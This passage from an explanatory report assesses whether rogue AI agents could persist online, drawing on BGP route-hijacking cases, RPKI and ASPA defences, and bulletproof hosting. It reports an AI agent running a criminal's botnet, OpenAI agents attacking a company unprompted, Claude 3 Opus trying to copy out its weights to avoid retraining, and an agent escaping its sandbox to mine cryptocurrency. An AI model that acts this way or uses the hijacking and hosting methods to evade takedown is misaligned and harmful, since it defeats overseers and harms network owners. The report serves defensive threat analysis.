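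Taking over a network is also a different task from copying a model. The Astra agents' own model stayed with OpenAI, so they didn't have to move any weights or start a model on the machines they had taken over. Together with Palisade's experiment, the result suggests that breaking in is no longer the hardest step for the best models. It does not yet show that an agent running on open weights could do the same.

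How soon open-weight models will catch up is uncertain. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models lagged the best closed models by six to ten months, and the institute has since measured a narrower gap. With a similar lag, an open-weight model would have Astra's hacking ability some time in 2027. But the institute cautions that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will match the sharp gains of closed models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

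### An AI agent running a criminal's botnet

At least one criminal has already used an AI agent to keep a botnet running. In TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise*, researchers from the security company Trend Micro analysed more than 200 logs of a Russian-speaking criminal's sessions with Google's Gemini agent, covering about a month in March and April 2026. The botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic. The criminal typed instructions in Russian, and the agent wrote the software, managed the infected computers, fixed faults and proposed improvements he had not asked for.

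In March, security products began blocking the infected machines' connections to the old command server, and the criminal told the agent to move the operation to a new one. The agent had the replacement running in six minutes, and the criminal did none of the repair work. Criminals move servers this way to survive takedowns, and it normally takes some skill.

But the botnet was down for longer than six minutes. When the criminal came back from a break more than an hour and a half later, no infected machine had reconnected. The agent eventually worked out that the old server was interfering and told him to shut it down. All the machines were back 2 hours and 40 minutes after his original instruction. His absence caused part of the delay, but an agent running on its own would have had to notice the fault itself and would have needed a way to turn off the old server.

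TrendAI concludes that takedowns still work but achieve less when an attacker can rebuild this quickly. Trend Micro sells defences against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the timings come from the criminal's own logs. An AI agent in a new session could rebuild the whole operation from instructions that fitted on four printed pages. Arresting the criminal or cutting off his access to AI models would therefore disrupt him more than seizing a server, because he can replace most of what a seizure destroys.

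The agent was also much less independent than its speed suggests. The criminal supplied the servers and accounts and chose what to attack. The agent's model ran on Google's servers, not on the clinic's computers. The agent sometimes refused requests, including one for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, and the logs show that he gave up on requests he could not get past its safeguards. In a separate attempt to get into a company's systems with stolen passwords, the agent lost track of what it was doing because the session had grown too long.

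This is a single, small case. The malicious agent mentioned above, which hijacked other people's exposed models and recruited agents for cryptocurrency mining, suggests that criminals are also trying to stop their agents from depending on a single AI company. A criminal who succeeded would have an agent much closer to a self-run one.

### Whether criminals are the nearer danger

Outside experts who commented on Palisade's experiment were more worried about criminals who use agents than about rogue agents. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that the experiment consisted of fairly standard break-in tasks, and that criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks were the more realistic near-term concern. He considered self-replication less urgent than ransomware and stolen passwords. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School,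 called the system "a worm with a planner attached", referring to a type of program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

The evidence mostly supports them. Laboratory agents needed researchers to provide machines, access and usually the instruction to copy themselves. A criminal can provide all of these, and can also pay bills, pass an identity check or pay someone else to do it, and step in when the agent gets stuck. In its tests up to late 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

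Models in other laboratories have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent, from researchers linked to Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. These cases show that an agent may take computing power or try to escape without being asked, but none shows an agent surviving afterwards.

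Watkins and Casanova-Mazet were also speaking before July, when OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company without being told to. That weakens the argument that an agent needs a criminal to direct it to a target. Watkins's other argument, that a model as powerful as Mythos would need too many resources to copy itself, still looks right, but it applies only to the largest models. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model did as well as GPT-5.4 at breaking in and setting up a copy. A rogue agent that only needed to keep running would not have to be the most capable model available.

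A criminal could also create a persistent agent directly. If he used a company-hosted agent, like the one that ran the clinic botnet, arresting him and closing his account would end the operation. If he instead released an agent that carried its own weights and broke into new machines by itself, the copies would keep running after his arrest, and even he might not be able to stop them.

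## How does route hijacking work, and how long do hijacked addresses last?

A copy of an agent on someone else's machine can use that machine's internet address until the owner disconnects the machine or other networks block the address. OpenAI's agents lost an address this way in July, when Hugging Face had Modal lock them out. Criminals have sometimes got around such losses by taking over blocks of addresses that belong to other people. Some kept the addresses for minutes and others for years.

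### How traffic finds an address

The internet consists of nearly 90,000 separate networks, each with an identifying number, run by internet providers, hosting companies, universities and others. Using BGP, a network announces to its neighbours which address blocks it holds. Each neighbour adds its own number to the announcement and passes it on, so a distant network receives both the block and the path, the list of networks that traffic would cross to get there. The network at the far end of the path is called the origin.

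Suppose a university holds 65,536 addresses and announces them as one block. Its internet provider passes the announcement on, and routers around the world send traffic for those addresses to the university. Then a network on another continent announces a block of 256 of the same addresses. Routers always follow the announcement for the smaller block, so traffic for those 256 addresses goes to the second network. The university's other addresses work as before.

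A company with two offices can use this rule legitimately by announcing its whole block from one office and a small part of it from the other. Routers therefore receive announcements of new, smaller blocks all the time, and these are not suspicious in themselves.

Neighbours tend to believe announcements because BGP has no built-in way to check them. Cloudflare's *What is BGP hijacking?* explains that BGP relies on networks to tell the truth about which addresses they own. Jaw, Müller and colleagues (2024) note in *Serial BGP Hijackers* that running without central control helped the internet grow but also left it open to mistakes and abuse. Many false announcements are mistakes. In 2020 the Russian telecoms company Rostelecom announced more than 8,000 address blocks belonging to Amazon, Google and others for almost an hour. Outsiders often cannot tell whether such an event was deliberate.

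How much traffic a hijacker attracts depends mostly on the size of the address block it announces. *Estimating the Impact of BGP Prefix Hijacking* (Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues, 2021) found that if the hijacker announces the same block as the owner, some networks send their traffic to the hijacker and others to the owner. In the paper's simulations, with hijacker and victim chosen at random, half of all networks on average chose the hijacker's route. If the hijacker announces a smaller block within the owner's, no other route competes with it, so every network that does not filter the route out sends that block's traffic to the hijacker.

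A route hijacker gets traffic, or the use of some addresses. The computers that normally answer at those addresses stay under their owner's control. After thieves hijacked some of Amazon's addresses in 2018, Brave New Coin's *Ether wallet hack exploited weakness in the internet's infrastructure* quoted an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company's own services had not been "hacked or compromised". Amazon's machines kept running but stopped receiving some of their traffic, and the thieves needed their own server to answer it.

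An agent would therefore still have to find compute elsewhere. To carry out a hijack, it would also need access to a network that exchanges routes with other networks, because only such a network can announce a block of addresses. Home computers and most rented servers just use the routes their provider has chosen.

### The Softaculous hijack of August 2026

Softaculous makes software for web-hosting companies, including Virtualizor, a control panel for machines that each run many customers' virtual servers. Softaculous kept its update and billing servers at Hetzner, a German hosting company, on addresses within a block of 65,536. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August 2026, a false route appeared for 256 of these addresses. It led through NexonHost, a small Romanian hosting company, to a server that an attacker controlled.

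Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. In *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (2026), Madory thinks the route probably started in NexonHost's network, because either someone had broken into it or a customer had exploited gaps in its security. According to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026), neither NexonHost nor the upstream provider that carried the route had made a statement by early September.

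The false route spread widely. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) uses data from 368 networks that share their routes with RIPE, the internet registry for Europe and the Middle East. All 368 carried the false route at some point, and while it was active, typically about 72% carried it at any given time.

The hijack lasted about 33 hours, but the attacker received the diverted traffic for much less time. SecurityWeek's *Malicious Virtualizor Update Served via BGP Hijacking* (2026) reports 22 hours of intermittent diversion, which excludes a lull of about 11 hours in the middle. Even during those 22 hours the route kept dropping out, partly because many networks automatically suppress a route that changes too often. Virtualizor published snapshots taken every ten minutes, and the false route reached more than a third of the 368 networks in only 79 snapshots, or about 13 hours. This figure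 is rough because the route could have reappeared briefly between snapshots. The route almost vanished for nearly five hours of the first night.

To deliver a false update, the attacker had to redirect the traffic and also present a valid certificate, a digital document confirming that a server belongs to the website being contacted. Virtualizor's update program connects over an encrypted link and checks for one. The attacker obtained a genuine certificate from Let's Encrypt, a free issuer, 33 minutes after the false route appeared. Let's Encrypt tests whether an applicant controls a website by contacting the site from several places around the world, which guards against local hijacks. But Madory explains that the smaller block had no competing route, so enough of these tests reached the attacker's server for the application to pass.

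The attacker then sent a malicious update to any Virtualizor machine that checked for updates while its traffic was misrouted. The update program did not verify that packages came from Softaculous. Softaculous believes the update reached only "a handful of servers", but it cannot list them because the requests went to the attacker and never appeared in its logs. Ipregistry gives the only firm count from a victim, the hosting company AlbaHost, which found changes on 5 of its 34 machines.

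On a mailing list for network engineers, an operator who signed as Hank (2026) asked what the attacker had wanted, since nobody seemed to have made any money. The attacker may have wanted the machines themselves, each of which ran servers for other people. The malicious software remained on them after the false route had gone, which is the most worrying part of the case for persistence. The stolen addresses lasted a day and a half at most, but the attacker could keep access to the machines until their owners found and removed the software.

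### How the hijack ended

Hetzner did not warn Softaculous about the hijack, and Softaculous had to report it and escalate repeatedly before Hetzner acted. At 08:44 on 29 August, nearly 12 hours after the false route appeared, Hetzner began announcing the same 256 addresses itself. The two announcements were now equally specific, and most networks chose Hetzner's because its path was shorter. By 08:50, 341 of the 354 networks with a route for that 256-address block were using Hetzner's.

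Hetzner withdrew its announcement that afternoon, presumably thinking the attack was over. The false route returned at 19:55 and was steadier than before, reaching a large share of the networks in 53 of the next 59 snapshots. It lasted until Hetzner announced the small block again at 05:45 on 30 August, this time leaving the announcement in place. Ipregistry takes the false route's return as a sign that somebody was watching the routes and waiting. This seems likely, since the route came back by exactly the same path a few hours after Hetzner withdrew its announcement.

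Both times, Hetzner's announcement restored nearly all the traffic within minutes. The hijack lasted as long as it did because people took time to notice it and decide what to do, and because Hetzner stopped defending the block too early.

### Why RPKI marked the route valid

Hetzner had registered its block in RPKI, a system of signed records stating which network may announce an address block. Each record also sets the smallest piece of the block that the network may announce. Many networks check new routes against these records and reject any that conflict with them.

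The false route followed both rules. The attacker put Hetzner's network number at the far end of the path, so NexonHost appeared only to be carrying traffic to Hetzner. Hetzner's record also allowed routes to pieces of its address block as small as 256 addresses, although the company normally announced only the whole block. Every network that checked the route therefore found it valid.

The check worked as designed. It covers only the origin and the size of the block, and Sermpezis and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that RPKI cannot detect a faked link between two networks. But if Hetzner's record had permitted only the whole block, networks that check RPKI would have rejected the smaller one. Madory thinks this would have limited the route's spread enough for Let's Encrypt's tests to catch the attacker. In a discussion hosted by RIPE (2026), Cloudflare engineer Bryton Herdes agreed that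 a stricter record would have made the hijack much less effective. Hetzner had tightened its record by 3 September.

### The forged request in the LACNIC case

APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes how an attacker used simple deception to get hold of a network's identity and hijacked addresses belonging to LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, three times in July 2025. The hijacks lasted about 20, 15 and 5 minutes.

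A hijack of LACNIC's addresses first showed up when a user's email failed to arrive. It was late in the evening and looked like a routine fault, so staff left it until the next day. They then found that networks with no right to the addresses had been announcing them. The routes ran through a network number belonging to a small internet provider in Indonesia, and investigators at first suspected the provider.

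The Indonesian provider was also a victim. The attacker had used forged documents and a similar domain name to impersonate it and request an internet connection from a multinational upstream provider. The upstream provider agreed without properly checking who was asking, which let the attacker announce other people's addresses under the stolen identity. LACNIC, APNIC (the registry for the Asia-Pacific region) and the Indonesian registry together worked out that the request was fraudulent, and the upstream provider ended the connection.

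APNIC first describes the false routes as reaching only a small part of the internet, but later says they spread widely. The routes appeared briefly and irregularly, which suggests that the attacker was testing what would get through. The same network number had been involved in similar events affecting four of the world's five regional registries, so the connection may have been useful to the attacker for much longer than 40 minutes.

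Of the hijacks described here, this one depended most on a skill AI models might have, because the crucial step was writing a convincing request. Models have had trouble with identity checks, but the check in this case was weak. A phone call to the Indonesian provider's registered contact would probably have exposed the fraud.

### Earlier thefts and a spyware operator's lost server

In April 2018, thieves hijacked addresses belonging to Amazon to steal cryptocurrency. Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018) reports that they held five address ranges for about two hours. Amazon used these addresses for the servers that tell other computers where to find its customers' websites. The thieves answered in Amazon's place and sent people trying to reach MyEtherWallet, an online cryptocurrency wallet, to a copy of the site on a server in Russia. The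 Internet Society puts the theft at about $150,000. A hijack in 2014 brought in $83,000 in bitcoin.

The MyEtherWallet hijack was easy to notice and affected only some places. According to Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies*, the thieves' servers answered only address lookups for MyEtherWallet, so some people got errors when they tried to reach other sites that relied on the same Amazon service. The false route misled Cloudflare's own public lookup service only in Chicago, Sydney and nine other cities. Two hours was still enough, because the thieves needed only a few people to log in.

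A 2013 hijack had an aim closer to persistence, which was to restore contact with infected computers. Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware to governments, and a special operations unit of Italy's military police used it to monitor suspects' computers. The spyware's command server was at Santrex, a bulletproof host that KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes as a haven for spammers. When Santrex's addresses became unreachable, the police lost contact with the computers. OODA Loop's *Hacking Team orchestrated brazen BGP hack to hijack IPs it didn't own* (2015) reports that the Italian web host Aruba then announced 256 of Santrex's addresses for six days in August 2013, at the direction of Hacking Team and the police.

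The hijack restored contact because the spyware was still running and trying to reach its old address. *How Hacking Team Helped Italian Special Operations Group with BGP Routing Hijack* (Toonk and Mahjoub, 2015) found that public routing data supported the story in Hacking Team's leaked emails. The hijack had escaped public attention for two years when those emails came out in 2015. The addresses were already unreachable when Aruba announced them, which probably explains why nobody complained.

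This case shows how borrowed addresses could help scattered programs survive, by reconnecting them after they lose their command server. But the people behind it had unusual advantages. They were police officers, an established hosting company with its own network made the announcement for them, and they needed the addresses for only a few days.

### Years of hijacking by Bitcanal

The best-known long-running hijacker was Bitcanal, a Portuguese web-hosting company. *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers*, by Testart, Richter and colleagues, traced its most active network from 2014 to 2018. The network announced 1,495 different address blocks, nearly one new block a day, and about 300 at its peak in 2016. Some of the blocks belonged to the attorney general of Texas. Anti-spam groups linked Bitcanal to large amounts of junk email. Spammers go through addresses quickly because mail services block the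 ones they send from.

Public reports of the hijacking began in September 2014, but Bitcanal stayed online for almost four more years. A large German internet exchange, where networks swap traffic directly, expelled it in 2017, but other exchanges kept it connected. On 25 June 2018, the security researcher Ronald Guilmette emailed a network operators' mailing list, describing recent hijacks and asking why big carriers still did business with Bitcanal.

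Guilmette's email got results in about two weeks. APNIC's *Shutting down the BGP Hijack Factory* (2018) describes how two international carriers, GTT and Cogent, dropped Bitcanal straight away. Bitcanal found a replacement carrier, which dropped it after learning of its reputation. Some of the address blocks it had been announcing moved to another host, which soon dropped them too. The major exchanges in London and Amsterdam also disconnected Bitcanal, and its last important upstream provider, in Portugal, cut it off on 10 July. One related network found a new connection and came back.

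Bitcanal constantly changed blocks, so its long survival is weak evidence of how long a stolen block lasts. It kept its contracts with carriers, its several network numbers and its places at the exchanges while individual hijacks began and ended. When the carriers withdrew their services, Bitcanal could no longer use any of its addresses, stolen or legitimate.

Fraud against a registry can last for years without any false route. In 2019 American prosecutors charged Amir Golestan, who ran a hosting company called Micfo, with using shell companies to obtain more than 700,000 addresses from ARIN, the registry for North America. Golestan pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to five years in prison. Other networks had no reason to reject the addresses, because ARIN's records listed the shell companies as the holders. RPKI would not have helped, since it relies on the same records.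 But the scheme required a set of companies with plausible owners and paperwork, and ARIN could revoke the registrations once it discovered the fraud.

### How the cases compare

| Case | How long it lasted | How it came to light | What the hijacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team, 2013 | Six days | Leaked emails, two years later | Renewed contact with spyware |
| Bitcanal, 2014–2018 | Almost four years after the first public report | Published reports from 2014 | A changing supply of addresses |
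| MyEtherWallet, 2018 | About two hours | Errors on other websites | About $150,000 |
| LACNIC, 2025 | About 40 minutes, spread over three days | An email that never arrived | Probably information about which routes would spread |
| Softaculous, 2026 | About 33 hours, with wide reach for about 13 | A complaint from Softaculous | Access to a small number of servers |

In the two most recent cases, people discovered the hijacks because something stopped working or went to the wrong place. The hijackers who lasted longer either used addresses whose owners were absent or slow to object, or relied on companies that kept carrying their traffic.

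Different parties had the power to end each hijack. Hetzner could recover its traffic alone because it held the addresses and could announce them itself. In the LACNIC case, the attacker lost the connection only when the upstream provider ended it, and three registries first had to establish who the real customer was. Bitcanal had so many connections that no single carrier or exchange could take it offline. Carriers and exchanges in several countries had to drop it, though each could have done so years earlier.

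### What measurements of repeat hijackers show

Famous cases may not be typical. Testart and colleagues studied a larger group, picking out 23 networks that had been repeatedly accused of hijacking in five years of messages on a network operators' mailing list. They compared these with legitimate networks, using records of internet routes at five-minute intervals from 2014 to 2018. The accused networks typically announced a block of addresses for a total of about 27 days, compared with about 264 days for the legitimate ones. At that rate, a hijacker who always needed one working block would go through about 13 a year.

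This probably overstates how long a typical hijacked block lasts. The study chose its 23 networks because people had repeatedly complained about their hijacking, so it leaves out hijackers who were stopped at their first attempt. The networks may also have held some of the blocks legitimately. And the study covered only networks that claimed to be the origin of a block, so it would have missed the Softaculous hijack, in which the false route listed the true origin.

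Testart and colleagues also trained a program to find other networks that behaved like the 23. It picked out 934 of the roughly 19,000 networks they examined. Many of these were innocent, such as companies that announce their customers' addresses to protect them from attack.

Jaw and colleagues repeated the work with data from 2019 to 2023 and found no significant increase in this kind of activity. Of the original 23 networks, nine were still announcing addresses at the end of 2022, with a median of 131 blocks a day, up from 30. Another eight had network numbers that had gone out of use and then returned, possibly under new owners. Four had numbers that were no longer assigned to anyone, and two still had assigned numbers but announced no addresses.

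Jaw and colleagues could not confirm that the nine survivors were still hijacking, and some may have had poor management that later improved. Still, the results suggest that a public accusation often has no lasting consequence for a network. The results are less informative about brief attacks, because Jaw and colleagues used one snapshot a day, taken at midnight UTC. All three of the LACNIC hijacks would have fallen between snapshots.

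### What the defences catch and miss

RPKI catches the simplest hijacks, where a network claims to originate someone else's block, if the holder has registered the block and other networks check the record. It is also good at limiting accidents. It misses hijacks that name the true origin, and a loosely written record makes these much more powerful. Jaw and colleagues cite a measurement in which the share of networks checking routes rose from 6% to 12% between 2022 and 2023. The practical effect is larger than those figures suggest, because Ipregistry reports that most large carriers now reject routes that fail the check, and a small network gets some protection if its carrier does the checking.

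A newer system called ASPA (Autonomous System Provider Authorization) could catch the kind of false path used against Softaculous. A network publishes a signed list of its upstream providers, and any network that checks the list can reject a path that shows an unlisted network carrying the traffic. NexonHost was not one of Hetzner's providers, so the false route would have failed. APNIC thinks ASPA would also have made the LACNIC attack far harder.

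Very few networks use ASPA yet. Ipregistry cites a count from 2 September 2026 that found 2,543 networks with a published list, or 2.89% of networks on the internet, and even fewer check the lists. Neither Hetzner nor the networks that carried the false route had published one. Use may grow quickly, because the registries for Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region have all started accepting the lists since December 2025. But until adoption is widespread, hijackers could still find networks that don't use ASPA.

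Upstream providers can filter routes with existing technology, by keeping a list of the address blocks each customer may announce and ignoring everything else. The engineers in RIPE's discussion found that neither NexonHost's registered list of routes nor its upstream provider's included Hetzner, so they assumed that nobody had been filtering. A filter at the upstream provider would have stopped the false route before it reached the rest of the internet. Ipregistry reports that sixteen neighbouring networks instead accepted the route from that provider and passed it on.

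Filtering depends on every provider doing it well and knowing who its customers are. In the LACNIC case, the provider had connected someone impersonating an Indonesian company. Filtering against a list of the addresses the real company could announce would have limited the damage but not revealed the fraud. APNIC recommends that providers confirm requests with the contacts in the registry's records and stop accepting letters of authorisation, which are easy to forge.

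Public route monitoring has the widest coverage because a hijack has to be visible to work. Several projects collect and publish routes from hundreds of networks, which let outsiders reconstruct the Softaculous hijack almost minute by minute. Madory argues that an alert should have caught Hetzner's attention, since nearly all traffic for a new piece of its block was suddenly passing through a little-known hosting company. The data can also point to the network where a false route entered, but not to the person responsible.

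But somebody still has to respond when monitoring detects a hijack. *A Survey among Network Operators on BGP Prefix Hijacking* (Sermpezis, Kotronis and colleagues, 2018) found that many of the 75 operators it surveyed relied on outside services to detect hijacks and on manual responses that could take several hours. Monitoring can also miss hijacks that are very brief or reach only a few networks. APNIC reports that during the Bitcanal affair, several exchanges had not kept the records they needed to check the accusations.

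### Whether an agent could rely on hijacked routes

The record suggests that hijacked routes are much better suited to brief actions than to lasting operation. Two hours were enough to steal cryptocurrency, and about 13 hours of being widely reachable were enough to put malicious software on a few servers. An agent that relied on a stolen block to stay reachable would have to keep it for weeks, but the owner can often take the traffic back in minutes. Each replacement block would require another public announcement, which could attract attention.

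An agent may also not need hijacked addresses, because any machine it has broken into or rented already has a working address. Hijacked addresses would help mainly if other networks had blocked the agent's existing ones, or if scattered copies had lost contact with one another, as the Italian police's spyware had lost contact with its command server. Losing a hijacked route would cut the copies off from whatever they reached through it, but would not stop a model running on its own machine.

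Bitcanal is the strongest evidence that hijacking can go on for years. But it was a company with customers, contracts and connections to carriers in several countries, and it survived because other companies kept doing business with it. An agent could not get all that from the hijack itself. It would have to deceive a provider, break into a network that could announce routes, or find a human accomplice who ran one. The LACNIC case shows that deceiving a provider is possible, but the attacker announced LACNIC's addresses for only 40 minutes in total and lost the connection after the registries shared information.

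The more serious danger is that an agent could keep access to machines after a short hijack ends. The servers that installed the false Virtualizor update were still unsafe after Hetzner recovered its addresses. If an agent gained access this way, defenders would have to find and clean each machine, and in this case even Softaculous could not identify the affected servers.

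## What does bulletproof hosting provide, and what ends it?

An agent that rents from a bulletproof host doesn't have to hide from the host, as it would from the owner of a server it had broken into. Customers are mostly paying for delay, because the host is slow to deal with complaints and may help them move if a supplier or the police act anyway.

In October 2026 American authorities seized the web domain of one such host, Virtualine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes a Virtualine advertisement for an "additional protection plan". Under the plan, if police made an official request about a customer, Virtualine would move the customer's server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch it back on. Virtualine's advertisements ruled out sexual images of minors, but it kept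 hosting a site that traded in them after police in three countries had sent notices about the site.

### Who supplies what

A hosting business needs a building with power and cooling, servers, internet addresses, a connection to the rest of the internet, and a way to find and bill customers. In the simplest kind of bulletproof host, one company owns or controls all of these. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) reports that most of the active hosts tracked by Spamhaus, an organisation that fights spam and online crime, now split these parts among several companies.

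In a typical arrangement, a data centre rents out space and power. A second company keeps its machines there, and a third rents out virtual servers on them. A broker leases the IP address blocks, and an upstream provider carries the traffic. The customer may deal only with a reseller whose website mentions none of these companies.

A complaint about a server can go from one party to the next without anyone dealing with it, even if every answer is true. Arnold describes a data centre that refers the complaint to the company whose machines it houses, which refers it to the owner of the server. The owner knows the customer only by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider replies that it just carries traffic and cannot police it.

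Some of these companies may secretly belong to the host. Spamhaus knows of cases in which a supplier passed a police request on to the people running the host, who could then warn customers or destroy evidence.

Dividing the business this way also makes each part easier to replace. Arnold considers owning a data centre increasingly a liability, because moving out is slow and expensive. Address brokers have made addresses easier to replace too. If one broker takes back a block, the host leases another elsewhere. Most hosts seem to prefer leasing to using hijacked blocks, which tend to stay the same for long periods and appear on common blocklists.

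### What the MaxiDed records revealed

The most detailed evidence about the business comes from MaxiDed, a host that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. Police recovered its internal database, and *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed more than seven years of its records. The records appear genuine because they match what police collected by wiretapping the company's server for over two years before the raid.

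MaxiDed ran an online marketplace where it and 14 outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies. It had no network or IP addresses of its own. Many listings stated which kinds of abuse the customer could commit. The customer paid in advance, the merchant rented the server from the hosting company, and MaxiDed kept 20% of the price. Noroozian and colleagues traced the servers to 394 hosting companies. Most merchants seem to have bought servers from these companies like any other customer, without a special agreement.

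Permission to commit abuse did not cost much. The median price of a physical server was $146 a month if the listing allowed abuse and $95 if it did not. For virtual servers, the medians were $35 and $25. Prices were much higher only for the activities most likely to provoke complaints.

Customers got little protection for the extra money. Hosting companies ended the leases early on about 20% of the servers that allowed abuse, compared with 16% of the others. MaxiDed gave no refunds and sometimes charged extra to restore service. One customer had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get back a server that had been suspended after complaints.

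Customers adapted by treating servers as disposable. Those with the riskiest uses typically paid for about one month at a time, and file sharers for about three. Noroozian and colleagues suggest calling such a company an "agile abuse enabler" because it makes abuse cheap and leaves customers to cope with the shutdowns.

MaxiDed's business was smaller and less profitable than its reputation would suggest. Only 6,782 users ever bought a server, and about a third of them never bought one that allowed abuse. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period and had about $280,000 left after paying its suppliers, before covering staff, offices and equipment. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. Supply also far exceeded demand, with customers buying only about a fifth of the nearly 15,000 listings that allowed abuse.

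Noroozian and colleagues looked for a point where outsiders could have disrupted MaxiDed's business. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the servers that allowed abuse, but merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. Two merchants offered 89% of the listings that allowed abuse, which made them a better target, but investigators would probably have needed inside information to identify them. Public registry records for a sample of server addresses never pointed to MaxiDed.

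That left two options, shutting down the marketplace or raising its costs. MaxiDed's profits were so thin, the researchers argue, that even a small increase in costs might have made it unsustainable. This is uncertain, because the people who ran MaxiDed also ran a file-sharing service, DepFile, on marketplace servers that it never paid for. DepFile made about $4.4 million in profit, so they could have afforded to run MaxiDed at a loss to keep the free servers.

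### McColo and the return of spam

Before resellers became common, a single disconnection could take a whole host offline. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed command servers for several major botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's daily spam to the machines those servers controlled. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* recounts that Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years. McColo's two upstream providers cut it off in November 2008, after a Washington Post report that drew on researchers' evidence.

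When McColo was shut down, Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall immediately by about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some companies counted only the messages that had got past their first filters. Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* confirmed the drop using email that arrived at a British internet provider.

On 15 November, McColo found a reseller that connected it to another carrier, Telia. The infected computers started sending spam again until Telia cancelled the connection a few hours later. The earlier disconnection had left both McColo's servers and the infected computers working, so restoring a route between them was enough to restart the spam.

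The botnets' owners then found other hosts, and spam began to rise again after about two weeks. The security company Symantec estimated that spam had fallen by half, and that spam and botnet activity were back to 80% of their earlier level by 23 December (eWeek, 2008). Virus Bulletin cites Google figures showing that spam fully recovered in the second half of March 2009, four months after the disconnection. Total spam only roughly measures how McColo's customers fared, because rival spammers may have taken some of their business. But Spamhaus reported soon after the disconnection that some of the command servers' work was already moving to hosts in Russia.

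Many of those command servers had previously been at Intercage, another American host, which went offline in October 2008. Cutting off a host can therefore be quick and effective without stopping its customers for long.

### How Stark Industries got ahead of sanctions

In 2025, governments imposed sanctions on several bulletproof hosts. Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in the sanctioning country to do business with a host, but they don't shut down its servers.

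The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a British-registered host, on 20 May 2025, along with the two Moldovan brothers who ran it, for enabling Russian state-backed cyberattacks and disinformation. Stark probably knew about the sanctions in advance. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* found that it had started moving its Russian address blocks to a new company in April. On 8 May, journalists with access to a leaked EU document reported that the brothers were on the sanctions list.

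Nine days after the sanctions, Stark's parent company announced that everything now belonged to a new brand, THE.Hosting. The legal entity behind it was WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself on its website as a recruitment firm. Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" because services continued with no lasting disruption. Stark had controlled its own network numbers and address blocks, which made it easier to transfer them to new companies.

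The sanctions also did not mention MIRhosting, a Dutch hosting provider that KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) identified as one of Stark's main connections. Recorded Future had not mentioned it either.

A year later, on 18 May 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men connected with WorkTitans and MIRhosting on suspicion of breaking the sanctions, and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reproduces a message in which THE.Hosting told customers that the data on their servers could not be recovered. Customers without copies elsewhere would have had to start again.

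MIRhosting's founder denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions, and says the equipment and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions took effect. MIRhosting says in The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) that it gave WorkTitans only space, power and a network connection, and had no access to customers' data. The investigation was continuing as of June 2026, and no court had convicted the company or its founder, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe*.

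A company that supplies only space and power may not know what its customers' machines are doing. That makes guilt hard to prove, and building a case takes time. Cian Heasley, a security consultant quoted by The Next Web, says hackers get away with using Western servers because police act slowly. The Next Web adds that the servers have often been copied elsewhere by the time investigators get warrants.

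### A host that outlasted its operator's arrest

The United States sanctioned another host, Aeza Group, in July 2025. In November it joined the United Kingdom and Australia in sanctioning Media Land, a host whose Russian operator had served ransomware gangs and other criminals for years. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) treats Media Land's service as still fully operational in April 2026.

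In late April, a customer complained that the service had been down for several days. A court record from 30 April shows that a Moscow court had put the operator under house arrest in a payment fraud case. Before the shutdown, Intel 471 was tracking 2,240 of his customers' domains. By June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still used his infrastructure.

About half of the original domains were still running on the same infrastructure weeks after the operator's arrest. Roughly another third had gone offline, but criminal websites are often short-lived, so the arrest may not explain all of those closures. Intel 471 suggests that somebody else was maintaining part of the service, or that customers were using servers the operator had already set up. If the second explanation is right, a customer's software can keep running for some time with nobody managing the host.

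The operator's equipment was spread across 19 hosting companies, so arresting him did not disconnect it. In July 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against him and two other Russians. Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports more than $62 million in losses from the attacks they allegedly aided.

Intel 471 says the bulletproof hosting market is breaking up as authorities pursue its established operators. Former resellers and new hosts are taking their customers, and at least one veteran host has stopped selling openly. Intel 471 thinks the newcomers may be less resilient and worse at hiding. Arnold does not expect a lasting decline. He thinks hosts that own all their equipment will survive mainly where police action is less effective, notably in Russia, while divided businesses continue to thrive in countries with stricter enforcement.

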